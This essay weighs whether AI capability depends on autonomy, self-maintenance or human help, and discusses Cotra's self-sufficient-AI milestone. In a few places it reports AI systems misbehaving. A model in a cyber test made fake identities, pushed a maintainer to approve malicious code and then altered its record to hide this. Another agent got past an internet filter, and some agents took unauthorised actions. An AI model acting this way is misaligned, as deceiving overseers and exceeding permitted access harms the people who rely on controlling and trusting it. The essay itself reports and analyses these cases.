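The verdict on agency provides little evidence about ability. A pocket calculator, the ChatGPT of 2023 and GPT-6 Astra all lack constitutive autonomy. An observer can therefore expect it to be missing whether an AI system is weak or strong, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. If strong ability required self-maintenance, a strong system without it would be impossible, and the absence of self-maintenance alone would prove weakness. The argument from missing autonomy to weak ability needs a premise of that sort, and Jaeger supplies one.

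### Schlienger's argument from code

Schlienger reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to biology in *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI*, a paper for a 2024 technology ethics conference. He argues that programming languages are human languages in the full sense. Code has meaning only within human practices of making meaning, so a machine that runs on code extends the thinking of the people who wrote it and use it. "The computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand", he writes. In his view, a machine presented as autonomous is a proxy that hides the people whose intentions it carries out.

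Schlienger supports his argument by claiming that humans have written every line of software code. That is no longer true, since the shop's agent wrote the two lines that corrected the sales tax. Besides, most of a language model's ability lies in billions of numerical parameters rather than in code. Engineers wrote the training program, but the training set the parameters, which no person chose or could read as a sentence. Schlienger considers the objection that his argument applies only to simple if-then programs, and he answers that even the most complex computing rests on binary distinctions, as language does. Even if this shows that a language model is a linguistic device, it does not show that the people who wrote the training program already knew, in any form, what the model would produce.

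Schlienger can fall back on the claim that whatever the agent writes descends from human language. This is true, and it supports his main concern, that companies should not escape responsibility by blaming their machines. But the human origin of an ability doesn't limit how great the ability can be. University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, a summary of the paper for general readers, reports him as holding that AI "cannot operate independently". This follows from his argument if it is a statement about meaning. Most readers will take it as a statement about behaviour, though, and an agent that works unattended through the night is a counterexample to that.

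### The premise about relevance

Jaeger's premise is that only a self-maintaining system can pick out what is relevant in an open-ended world. He borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, someone has already specified every possible state and what counts as success. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and most problems are not clearly defined. Organisms live in large worlds, so they have to decide what the problem is before they can solve it. He argues that algorithms only ever operate inside a small world that people built for them, however much data it contains.

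Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons for the premise. Relevance depends on goals, so nothing can be relevant to a system that wants nothing. Real motivation comes from the risk of death, which a program does not face. A program also cannot search through every feature that might matter in a situation, because those features form no definite list. To narrow the search, it would first have to decide which features are relevant to the narrowing, which requires another search with the same problem, and so on without end.

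The point about an endless series of searches is the most interesting, but it applies only to a system that must settle what is relevant before it acts. A system can instead start with habits that usually work and revise them when the results are bad. The bacterium got such habits from evolution, and a language model gets them from training. Jaeger and colleagues reply that people supplied the frame for the machine's training. That is true, but it again concerns where the ability came from.

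The bacterium is also a weaker example than it seems. Jaeger cites its ability to tell nutrients from toxins, but in 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* will swim towards chemicals it cannot digest if they fit the same receptors as chemicals it can. The cell distinguishes chemicals by how they fit its receptors, so it can make mistakes, even though the receptors exist because they help it survive. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, had already defined a behavioural form of autonomy that is partly decoupled from metabolism, which suggests that the two can be separated even in organisms.

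Another difficulty is that Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can *mimic* picking out what is relevant, and deny only that it can capture the process completely. They compare this limit with Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich formal system leaves some truths unprovable. The premise therefore matters for capability, as defined here, only if the mimicry must fail at some task that people care about, and we can look for such failures. Gödel's theorem proves that a gap exists without showing that it is large, and computers still prove theorems despite it.

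### Evidence from present agents

Jaeger says algorithms cannot compete with people at setting their own goals, using common sense in a particular situation, handling ill-defined problems with misleading information, or changing their frame of reference. He concedes that algorithms beat people at many well-defined tasks, including intricate mathematical proofs. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős problems are therefore not evidence against him, since Bloom chose the conjectures and a program could check the answers.

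Some of the mistakes agents make fit Jaeger's premise, but they favour it only slightly over more ordinary explanations. The shop's agent removed the tax on delivery charges because nothing in the request indicated that delivery mattered, and an experienced bookkeeper might have thought to ask. Barandiaran and Almendros cite evidence that good average scores can hide unpredictable failures, and that making models larger can make their errors harder to foresee. However, any imperfectly trained system would make mistakes of this kind, and people make them too.

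*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the related claim that a model cannot tell whether its output succeeded without an outside signal. This fairly describes a model that only returns text, but an agent can get the signal itself. The shop's agent ran the checkout program, read the total and compared it with the right one. The owner decided what the program was for, but she did not have to tell the agent that its first attempt had failed.

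The strongest evidence against the premise comes from agents whose instructions did not spell out the steps they took. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a report by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. In a cyber-security test, Anthropic's then unreleased Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The model had to work out that it needed one person's approval, that facts about that person might help, and that its own record could expose it. Fourie calls the evidence anecdotal, and a single episode does not show how reliably a model can do such things. Still, it is hard to describe this as a well-defined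 problem whose search space somebody had laid out in advance.

Jaeger could fairly answer that the model pursued a goal its testers had given it. The episode therefore supports his claim about where an AI system's goals come from, but counts against his claim about its abilities. It also casts some doubt on his forecast that AI would continue to rely on people to mediate its effect on the world. Fourie notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their systems took unauthorised, and in some cases illegal, actions in their external environments.

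More systematic evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the goal as well as reach it. Barandiaran and Almendros cited it as a test that was easy for people and hard for models. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the full version in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard set-up. Each game is still a small world in Jaeger's sense, since its designers fixed the rules, but the player doesn't know those rules, and most of the task is discovering what matters. If that required a living body, we would not expect systems without one to improve so much in six months.

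### Viruses, life support and a robot that mends itself

If ability required self-maintenance, the two should at least tend to go together. They often come apart, even among living things.

A virus has no metabolism and needs its host's machinery to make every protein, so it isn't autopoietic. Yet some viruses adjust to their circumstances. In 2017 Rotem Sorek's group at the Weizmann Institute reported that certain viruses of bacteria release a small molecule each time they infect a cell. When a lot of it has built up, which suggests that uninfected hosts are running out, later viruses tend to lie dormant in the host instead of killing it. The infected cell does maintain itself for a while, so a defender of the view can say that the cell is the real agent. But the virus brought the instructions for reading the signal, and the virus benefits. Nobody assigned it that task, so a system that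 does not maintain itself need not take its goals from a designer.

The bacterium that causes epidemic typhus can live and multiply only inside the cells of other organisms. It takes most of its amino acids from the host because it cannot make them, but it still builds its own membrane and proteins. By Maturana and Varela's definition it is autonomous, even though it is far more dependent than most bacteria and its abilities are very limited. Constitutive autonomy therefore does not measure how much help a system needs.

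Paul Alexander caught polio in Texas in 1952, at age six, and for about seventy years he relied on an iron lung, a machine that breathes for the person inside it. He became a lawyer and wrote a memoir. His cells went on rebuilding themselves, so the theory can still count him as autonomous, but whether it should count him as fully autonomous is disputed. Varela held that a system is either autopoietic or not. Froese and colleagues also cite the philosopher Mark Bickhard, for whom autonomy comes in degrees according to how much a system contributes to its own persistence. Bickhard's account implies that the iron lung reduced Alexander's autonomy, but the machine did not make him a worse lawyer. A patient in a deep coma who breathes unaided has a body that largely maintains itself but almost no ability to act.

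In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots in Bristol that returned to a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. A descendant that could also replace its own worn wheels from a shelf of spares, but did nothing else, would still not be autopoietic by the strict definition, because it would be fitting parts that somebody else made. On Bickhard's account it would have a little autonomy, which is more than the shop's agent has, even though it could not repair a checkout page as that agent can. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) finds the same pattern in existing research. Homeostatic agents, which have to keep quantities such as their energy level within safe limits, have a body and something to lose but do not converse. Personal assistants that remember their users can converse but have neither.

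Suppose an engineer installs the language model behind the shop's agent in this robot. The robot now keeps itself charged and can also correct sales tax, but its skill at tax comes entirely from the model and is no greater than before. Jaeger would object that installing software in a robot does not produce real embodiment, since people still supplied the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them. But even if the robot learned to make all its own parts, and so had closure, it is hard to see why that would improve its bookkeeping.

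*Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* describes an objection from the philosopher Justin Garson, who argues that many simple systems that nobody would call alive also satisfy closure of constraints. Supporters have tried to resist the objection, and the article defends closure as a source of models for biological experiments rather than a definition of life. If Garson is right, a system can have the organisation that is supposed to ground agency and still be able to do very little.

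### Whose goals they are

The view works much better as an account of agency. No current AI system needs anything the way a bacterium needs sugar. If a model hides what it did during a test, its training and its task explain this better than a struggle to stay alive does. So when the shop's owner tells the agent to fix the sales tax, she is not overruling an aim it had before she arrived, as she might be with an employee.

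The view does not settle who should be responsible for what an AI system does, because the law has never required an agent to be alive. Fourie points out that a corporation can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The view also does not imply that machines will always lack goals of their own. Cotra's self-sufficient population, in which robots make the chips that run the robots, might have organisational closure as a whole even if none of its members did. Varela believed that people could in principle build autopoietic systems at will, and he considered the decision to do so an ethical problem. An autopoietic machine could have its own reasons for refusing an order, even if it were worse than the shop's agent at everything the owner wanted done.

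## The view that capability and autonomy are separate

The shop's owner can change her agent's autonomy with one setting, without changing its skill. Many researchers think this example is typical. They think the people who build and run an AI system largely decide how much humans are involved in its work, so the amount of involvement is a poor guide to what the system can do.

### Autonomy as a design decision

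Feng and colleagues support this view with a thought experiment in which a user asks an agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT. The request and the agent's model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes. In one version, the user plans the research and opens the reports and data sets, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises pages on request and completes lines of code. In another, the agent does the whole job and delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its activity log or press an emergency off-switch. Someone who saw only the first version could easily underestimate what the agent can do.

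Even if an agent is capable of the second version, a developer might choose the first because users want to practise a skill themselves, or because mistakes would be expensive and somebody must be accountable for them. But human involvement does not always improve the result. Feng and colleagues point out that users who cannot follow very complex material may introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

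In the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) had already separated capability from autonomy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The researchers grade systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks, and use a separate scale for autonomy. To reach a given level of AGI, a system only has to show that it can do the tasks. If it also had to be deployed, legal and social obstacles would count against its ability. Greater capability, they write, "unlocks" more autonomous uses but doesn't determine which ones people adopt. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, an examiner will want the software switched off during a driving test.

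*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), a proposal for measuring self-directed behaviour, classifies these autonomy levels as descriptions of how people choose to deploy a system. The levels therefore measure what a system is allowed to do alone rather than what it could do.

The thought experiment shows that a system's ability and permission can differ, but not that they often do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems in use at ExxonMobil. It rates what each system can do and what it may do on separate scales, and in both cases the permission is one level below the ability. The first system maintains data from drilling sensors. It can find a gap in the data, diagnose the cause and start a job to fill the gap, but a person still approves the important steps because a bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the same data. The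 second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can query databases and run calculations on its own but only gives advice, partly because installing wrongly sized equipment at the bottom of a well is irreversible.

The first system is a fairly clear example of ability without permission. The second is less clear, because Zheng and colleagues say that interpreting the reports correctly often takes engineering judgment and unwritten knowledge. That seems to be a limit of the system itself. They also rated their own company's systems and report no trial at the higher level of autonomy, so the ratings are informed opinions rather than measurements.

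Still, their framework usefully treats capability as an upper limit on the autonomy a company can sensibly grant. An agent that gets good results unsupervised must be able to do the work. An agent that works under supervision may be barely adequate, or it may be able to do the whole job alone. Low autonomy is therefore much weaker evidence of low ability than successful autonomy is of high ability.

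### Help that weak and strong systems both need

The leading models of 2026 need data centres, electricity, engineers on shift, and people to write and grade training material, just as the leading models of 2023 did. But their mathematical ability is very different from that of the 2023 models.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. Some can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, from the Japanese technology site ASCII, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6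 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* by the Chinese technology writer henry (2026).

The first and last of these scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). But the errors cannot account for much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for any of them, the early score of 5% would mean that the best model solved only about 9% (5 ÷ 58) of the sound problems.

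OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems on which Epoch AI tests models. Epoch AI checked whether this had helped GPT-5.4 Pro and found that the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest, so there is no sign that leaked answers raised its score. That check does not cover GPT-6 Astra, but a leak would have to be very large to explain a rise from 9% to nearly 98%.

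Someone who judged the models by the staff and machinery they depend on would have reached the same conclusion in 2023 and 2026. They might even have wrongly ranked the newer models below the older ones, because the newer models use far more hardware.

### Permission mistaken for ability

In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and everyday running of its most capable models wherever they used tools. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an incident on 20 September triggered the pause. An agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

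A model without tools cannot run a program, search a database or edit a file. Measuring OpenAI's strongest models by the work they completed would therefore have shown a sharp drop, although taking away a model's tools does not change its parameters. OpenAI also abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. An unreleased model does no work for the public, however capable it is.

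The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They include human oversight and least privilege, the old rule in computer security that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. A company that follows these principles will restrict all its agents, even excellent ones.

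A test can also make a missing permission look like a lack of ability. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test of whether agents can earn money. One agent succeeds alone, and another could succeed if its user clicked "approve" once. If the test counts only unaided success, the second agent would fail, and a regulator might treat it as much safer than the first, even though any user could easily give that approval.

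Restrictions can still be evidence about the system. OpenAI had reason to worry about how its agents behaved, and staying within one's instructions is part of doing most jobs well. But how well a model behaves is a separate question from how capable it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, in none. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and the result did not prevent the pause three weeks later. A tight restriction may therefore be evidence that a company does not trust its model, but the model could still be highly capable.

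### A missing body, account or tool

The shop's agent cannot renew the insurance because it has no account with the insurer, and it cannot plug in a new router because it has no hands. An account or a tool is often easy to supply, so we can give the agent what it lacks and see whether it succeeds.

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, provides an unusually clear example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model. GPT-6 Astra scored the 62.7% mentioned earlier in the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. A second set-up also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that it can reuse earlier work. In this set-up it scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate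 as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model was the same in both runs.

Live Science reports the criticism that the second set-up is OpenAI's own and its rivals cannot use it. This is a good reason to prefer the lower score when ranking different companies' models. The higher score is more informative about capability, meaning what a model can do with suitable tools. A reader who saw only the lower score would have concluded that more than a third of the test was beyond the model.

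The effect of lacking a body is harder to test, because nobody can quickly give a model one and repeat the test. Morris and colleagues do not require physical tasks for AGI, and they observed in 2023 that AI's physical abilities lagged behind its other abilities. Lacking a body explains why a model can't change a fuse, but it doesn't show that the model could change one if it had a body. Controlling an arm is itself a skill, and a model that has never done it may be very bad at it. Until somebody runs the test, we don't know whether the model would succeed.

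### Needing instructions

A new bookkeeper spends her first morning finding out which accounts the shop uses, what the owner wants reported and when the tax return is due. Nobody concludes from this that she can't keep books. Neither she nor an AI agent could work out what an employer wants just from knowing accounting.

Sometimes a model needs little more than a request to reach a difficult result. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave an internal version a number of open mathematical problems, and it solved ten of them. At the prices customers paid for an earlier model, the text it generated to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, then solved one of the same problems in their ordinary chat windows. The problem concerned the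 existence of non-sofic groups, which are infinite algebraic structures that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense. thezvi concludes that the barrier is often just asking the right question. However, the earlier models had an advantage because the people asking already knew that a solution existed. Asking also isn't always enough, since OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success.

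Instructions differ in how much they leave the system to work out. Zheng and colleagues contrast a system that can follow the request "analyze this dataset" with one that can follow "build a market analysis report". The second request is hardly longer, but the system has to decide which data to look for and what the report should cover. At the other extreme, the shop's owner could tell her agent which two lines to change and what to put in them. If the agent succeeded only with those instructions, the owner would have found the fault herself.

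A system's results can also depend on how a person words the request. Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, an image generator released in 2022, drew better than most people, but that most users could not write prompts that produced images of that quality. Skilled users sold their prompts in online marketplaces. A system that needs an expert to word every request is less capable than one that can work out what an ordinary customer means. Needing to be told the goal does not make a system less capable, since even the most capable employee would need that.

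### Toasters and stranded explorers

In 2009 the British designer Thomas Thwaites set out to make an electric toaster from raw materials. He had bought the cheapest toaster he could find, for less than £4, and it contained about 400 parts. He collected iron ore from a disused mine and smelted it in a microwave oven, after a furnace made with a leaf blower had failed. He melted coins to get nickel. After nine months and almost £1,200, he plugged his toaster into the mains, and it worked for about five seconds before it started to melt.

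No single person knows how to mine copper, refine nickel, mould plastic and design a heating element, so Thwaites's toaster doesn't show that he was incompetent. A £4 toaster exists because thousands of specialists each do a small part. To argue that an AI system is weak because it cannot make its own chips is to compare a system working alone, like Thwaites, with humans who can rely on their entire economy.

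The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses stranded explorers to make a related point in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers copied the Yandruwandha by making flour from nardoo, a fern, but didn't know all the steps needed to make it safe. Henrich argues that the nardoo slowly poisoned them by destroying a vitamin they needed. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him.

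Henrich concludes that humans owe their success less to individual intelligence than to knowledge that groups build up over generations. On this view, much of what Burke could do belonged to the people who taught him, just as a sceptic about AI might say that much of what a language model can do belongs to the people who wrote its training text. We can credit the group or the individual, as long as we apply the same rule to people and machines.

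The explorers could not prepare nardoo safely. Their deaths are good evidence of that, but poor evidence about their skill at the things they had learned at home. Likewise, an AI system's inability to run a chip factory is poor evidence about its skill at other tasks. It does show that the system is less self-sufficient than a person, who can last for weeks in the wild without help, while a model stops when it loses power.

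### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long had to judge minds that cannot show what they know. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that AI researchers should borrow psychology's basic distinction between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error, but her knowledge of English is intact.

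The distinction has changed what psychologists believe about infants. Babies drop their toys without any apparent concern for gravity, which could mean they don't know that unsupported objects fall, but could also result from their poor control of their hands. When researchers instead had babies watch puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, the babies looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

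Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to talk, perhaps because their throats cannot make the sounds. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, and Firestone takes this as better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

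In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the same reasoning to language models. They complain that researchers readily say a model succeeded without understanding but rarely consider that it may have failed despite having the ability. In one study, humans beat language models at complicated grammatical constructions, but only the humans had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the humans or better.

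A dispute about letter analogies shows how hard it can be to tell an obstacle from a missing ability. Some language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", where the answer is MNQ. They did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting along an unfamiliar list, which the models of the time did badly unless they could run code.

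This kind of defence can excuse any failure, because a supporter can always say that the model had the knowledge but something got in the way. Nim's case suggests removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. If the score rises, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3, the obstacle was real; otherwise, the supporter should give up that excuse.

The opposite mistake is to treat independence as a sign of ability. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 nerve cells, finds its food, avoids some poisons and reproduces without human help. A thermostat can keep a house warm for years without attention. The shop's agent can correct an invoice, which neither of them can do, yet it stops whenever its owner forgets to approve an edit. Zheng and colleagues allow for such cases when they say that a company may give a less capable system more freedom if its task is narrow enough.

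### When test results make dependence redundant

If we can test a system directly, how much does it matter that people also help it? Philosophers of science say that one fact *screens off* another when, once we know the first, the second no longer changes the probability of the hypothesis we care about. Let *W* be the hypothesis that an agent is weak, *T* the result of a test and *D* the fact that people supervise it heavily. Then *T* screens off *D* if

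P(*W* | *T* and *D*) = P(*W* | *T*)

where the vertical line means "given".

Suppose 100 shops each have a coding agent, and 50 of the agents are strong and 50 are weak. All the agents take the same test, and 90% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak ones pass. The owners look only at the results. They heavily supervise 20% of the agents that passed, perhaps because some owners are nervous, and 80% of those that failed.

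| Test result | Strong, heavy supervision | Strong, light supervision | Weak, heavy supervision | Weak, light supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 9 | 36 | 1 | 4 |
| Failed | 4 | 1 | 36 | 9 |

Heavy supervision is good evidence that an agent is weak if the observer doesn't know the agent's test result. Of the 50 agents under heavy supervision, 37 are weak, so the probability that such an agent is weak is 74%. Once the observer learns that an agent passed, supervision adds no further evidence, because the owners based it on the test. Of the 50 agents that passed, 5 are weak (10%), and of the 10 that passed but are still under heavy supervision, 1 is weak (also 10%).

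In practice, a test rarely makes dependence completely redundant as evidence of capability. Owners also see their agents at work and may notice faults that the test missed. If the test included no delivery charges and an owner keeps correcting how her agent taxes them, her corrections are still evidence about that part of the job. A test makes dependence redundant only for the abilities it measures well. FrontierMath does this for hard mathematical problems with definite answers, but not for a six-month project, where the help a system needs may be some of the best evidence we have.

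### What long unaided work requires

The case for separation is weakest for long projects, because working alone for a long time takes particular abilities. The owner can change a setting to stop her agent asking for approval, but she can't make it notice its mistakes, remember last month's decisions or learn how her shop works. Feng and colleagues themselves accept that capability can influence autonomy, and they warn that simple errors can compound over many steps if the user doesn't intervene.

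Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. It will complete a 4-step job about 96% of the time (0.99⁴), but a 100-step job only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Suppose a second agent makes just as many errors but corrects nine out of ten of them itself. Only 1 step in 1,000 then stays wrong, and the agent completes the 100-step job about 90% of the time. A person who checks the first agent's work is supplying an ability to correct errors that the second agent already has. A test made up of short tasks would hardly reveal this difference, because the two agents complete 4-step jobs 96% and 99.6% of the time.

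Zheng and colleagues' own data system illustrates this. Each of its component agents usually reasons for only three or four steps before handing on its results, because language models become less reliable over longer chains. This limit would remain even if the company let the system take any action. At the start of 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. She thought this explained why they did worse than people on long, open-ended projects even though they beat human experts at single tasks. She gave the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which could not run a profitable vending machine. Later models may do better, but a model that needs someone to run the machine for it lacks the ability to run it, and more permission would not change that.

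A weak agent is therefore more likely than a strong one to need certain kinds of help, provided both have the information and tools they need. If an owner has to find errors that the agent could have found by running the program, the agent is checking its work poorly. If she has to make the same correction every week, the agent is not learning from it, and if she has to remind it of what they agreed last month, its memory is poor. An agent that repeats a failed search until somebody stops it cannot recover from getting stuck. When a person has to divide a job into small pieces before the agent can do any of it, the person is doing the planning.

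The need for other kinds of help is only weakly related to ability, or not related at all. Such help includes electricity, repairs, passwords, legal signatures and the choice of what the shop should sell.

An AI system's questions can be a sign of ability or of a lack of it. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities a general system needs, and they suggest that more autonomous uses of AI may work well only if the system has this ability. A bookkeeping agent that asks a shop's owner whether the shop charges tax on delivery is doing what a good bookkeeper would do. If it guessed instead, it would take less of her time but might get her fined.

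An agent's requests for approval are also ambiguous until we know how the owner responded. If she approves 100 edits and all of them are correct, the agent is probably strong and working under a cautious rule. But if she correctly rejects 30 of them, those 30 mistakes would have reached her checkout page without the approval step.

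## The view that survival without humans is the milestone to watch

Ajeya Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in January 2026 because she thought the usual one, AGI, had become too vague. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, she describes a conference panel where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists expected it by 2030. But eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, which is hard to reconcile with AI that can do every job. When Cotra questioned some of them, they fell back on a much weaker definition of AGI. Her own test, whether AI systems could carry on if every human died, is harder to reinterpret in this way.

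### What the machines would have to do

If everyone died at once, the shop's agent would keep working until the power station that supplies its data centre broke down or ran out of fuel. Backup generators might then keep it running for a few more days. To last longer, AI systems would need robots to run the grid and to repair and eventually replace everything that wears out, from cooling pumps to the roof.

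Cotra's definition also requires the systems to keep copying themselves. According to Planned Obsolescence, they could at first do this by training smaller models to do the same work, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would need more chips, and robots would have to take over every stage of chip-making, from mining quartz to running the lithography machines that use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Those machines wear out, so the systems would also have to build replacements, along with new robots, buildings and power stations. Over the centuries they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with their own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which Cotra expects to require new science.

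A model could have all these skills and still not be self-sufficient. If people were still running the power stations when they all died, the AI systems might not be able to build and deploy robots in time to save the grid. The milestone therefore depends on deployment as well as capability. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, had proposed a similar test by the end of 2024. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reports, in translation, that he would call an AI system AGI if it could continue civilisation by itself after all humans had suddenly vanished and it had been given a robot body. His test is mainly about capability because it supplies the body, whereas Cotra's requires the AI systems to have the robots already.

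Cotra regards the dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about something important. She thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by at most a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. That is plausible for chip design but less so for mines and power stations, which need permits and inspections in most countries. However, Cotra points out that AI companies can take over slow suppliers' work.

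A later post in Planned Obsolescence uses farming to show how machines can do most of the work and still depend entirely on people. If farmers had to give up their machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. But if nobody could do any farm work, the combine harvesters would sit unused and output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. Cotra uses the term *adequacy* for the first point at which machines alone can produce anything. A barely self-sufficient AI population would have reached adequacy in making chips, power and robots.

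### Von Neumann's automaton and NASA's lunar factory

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. A machine that works from a plan would seem to need a plan of itself, which would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this with a design in four parts:

1. A constructor builds any machine from a description of it.
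2. A copier duplicates any description.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and gives the duplicate description to the new machine.
4. A description covers the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The description does not have to describe itself, because the constructor follows it as instructions and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both of these ways.

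Von Neumann's machine took its parts from a well-stocked store, which left out the problem of making them. NASA took up that problem in a 1980 summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, which sketched a factory on the Moon that would build more factories out of lunar soil. The engineers used *closure* to mean the extent to which such a factory could supply its own needs, and they thought it could reach 90% to 96%. They called the rest "vitamin parts", after the nutrients a body needs in small amounts but cannot make. These were light, intricate items, such as microelectronics and precision instruments, that would have to come from Earth.

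If a factory can make a fraction *c* of the mass of each new factory, then every tonne of imported parts allows it to grow by

1 ÷ (1 − *c*) tonnes

At 90% closure, each tonne of imports supports 10 tonnes of growth, and at 96% it supports 25. In both cases, growth stops when the imports stop. AI systems have a harder problem than the lunar factory, because the parts NASA planned to import include chips, which a growing AI population needs most.

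*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to maintain themselves, including self-repair, spare parts and a sustainable energy supply. Several language models rated how hard each would be to develop. Yamakawa concludes that complete self-sustainability could take more than a century, though human help could shorten this considerably. The ratings are weak evidence, since language models have little basis for predicting robotics in 2100 beyond guesses people have already made.

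### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when self-sufficient AI might arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never arrives.

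Lee relies heavily on his experience of earlier forecasts. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University in Virginia. The wheeled robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour, and they worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough, and suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profits held them back.

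Cotra expects AI systems to become much more intelligent while companies automate both physical work and software. She told 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s, AI will probably outperform the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely by computer. Such systems could direct people to build robots for them, and might run the whole chain from raw materials to chips within a year or two.

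### Robot brains or robot bodies

Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but Cotra suspects that the robots' AI limits their usefulness more than their hardware does. If so, many existing robots could be put to work as soon as a better model was ready. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough.

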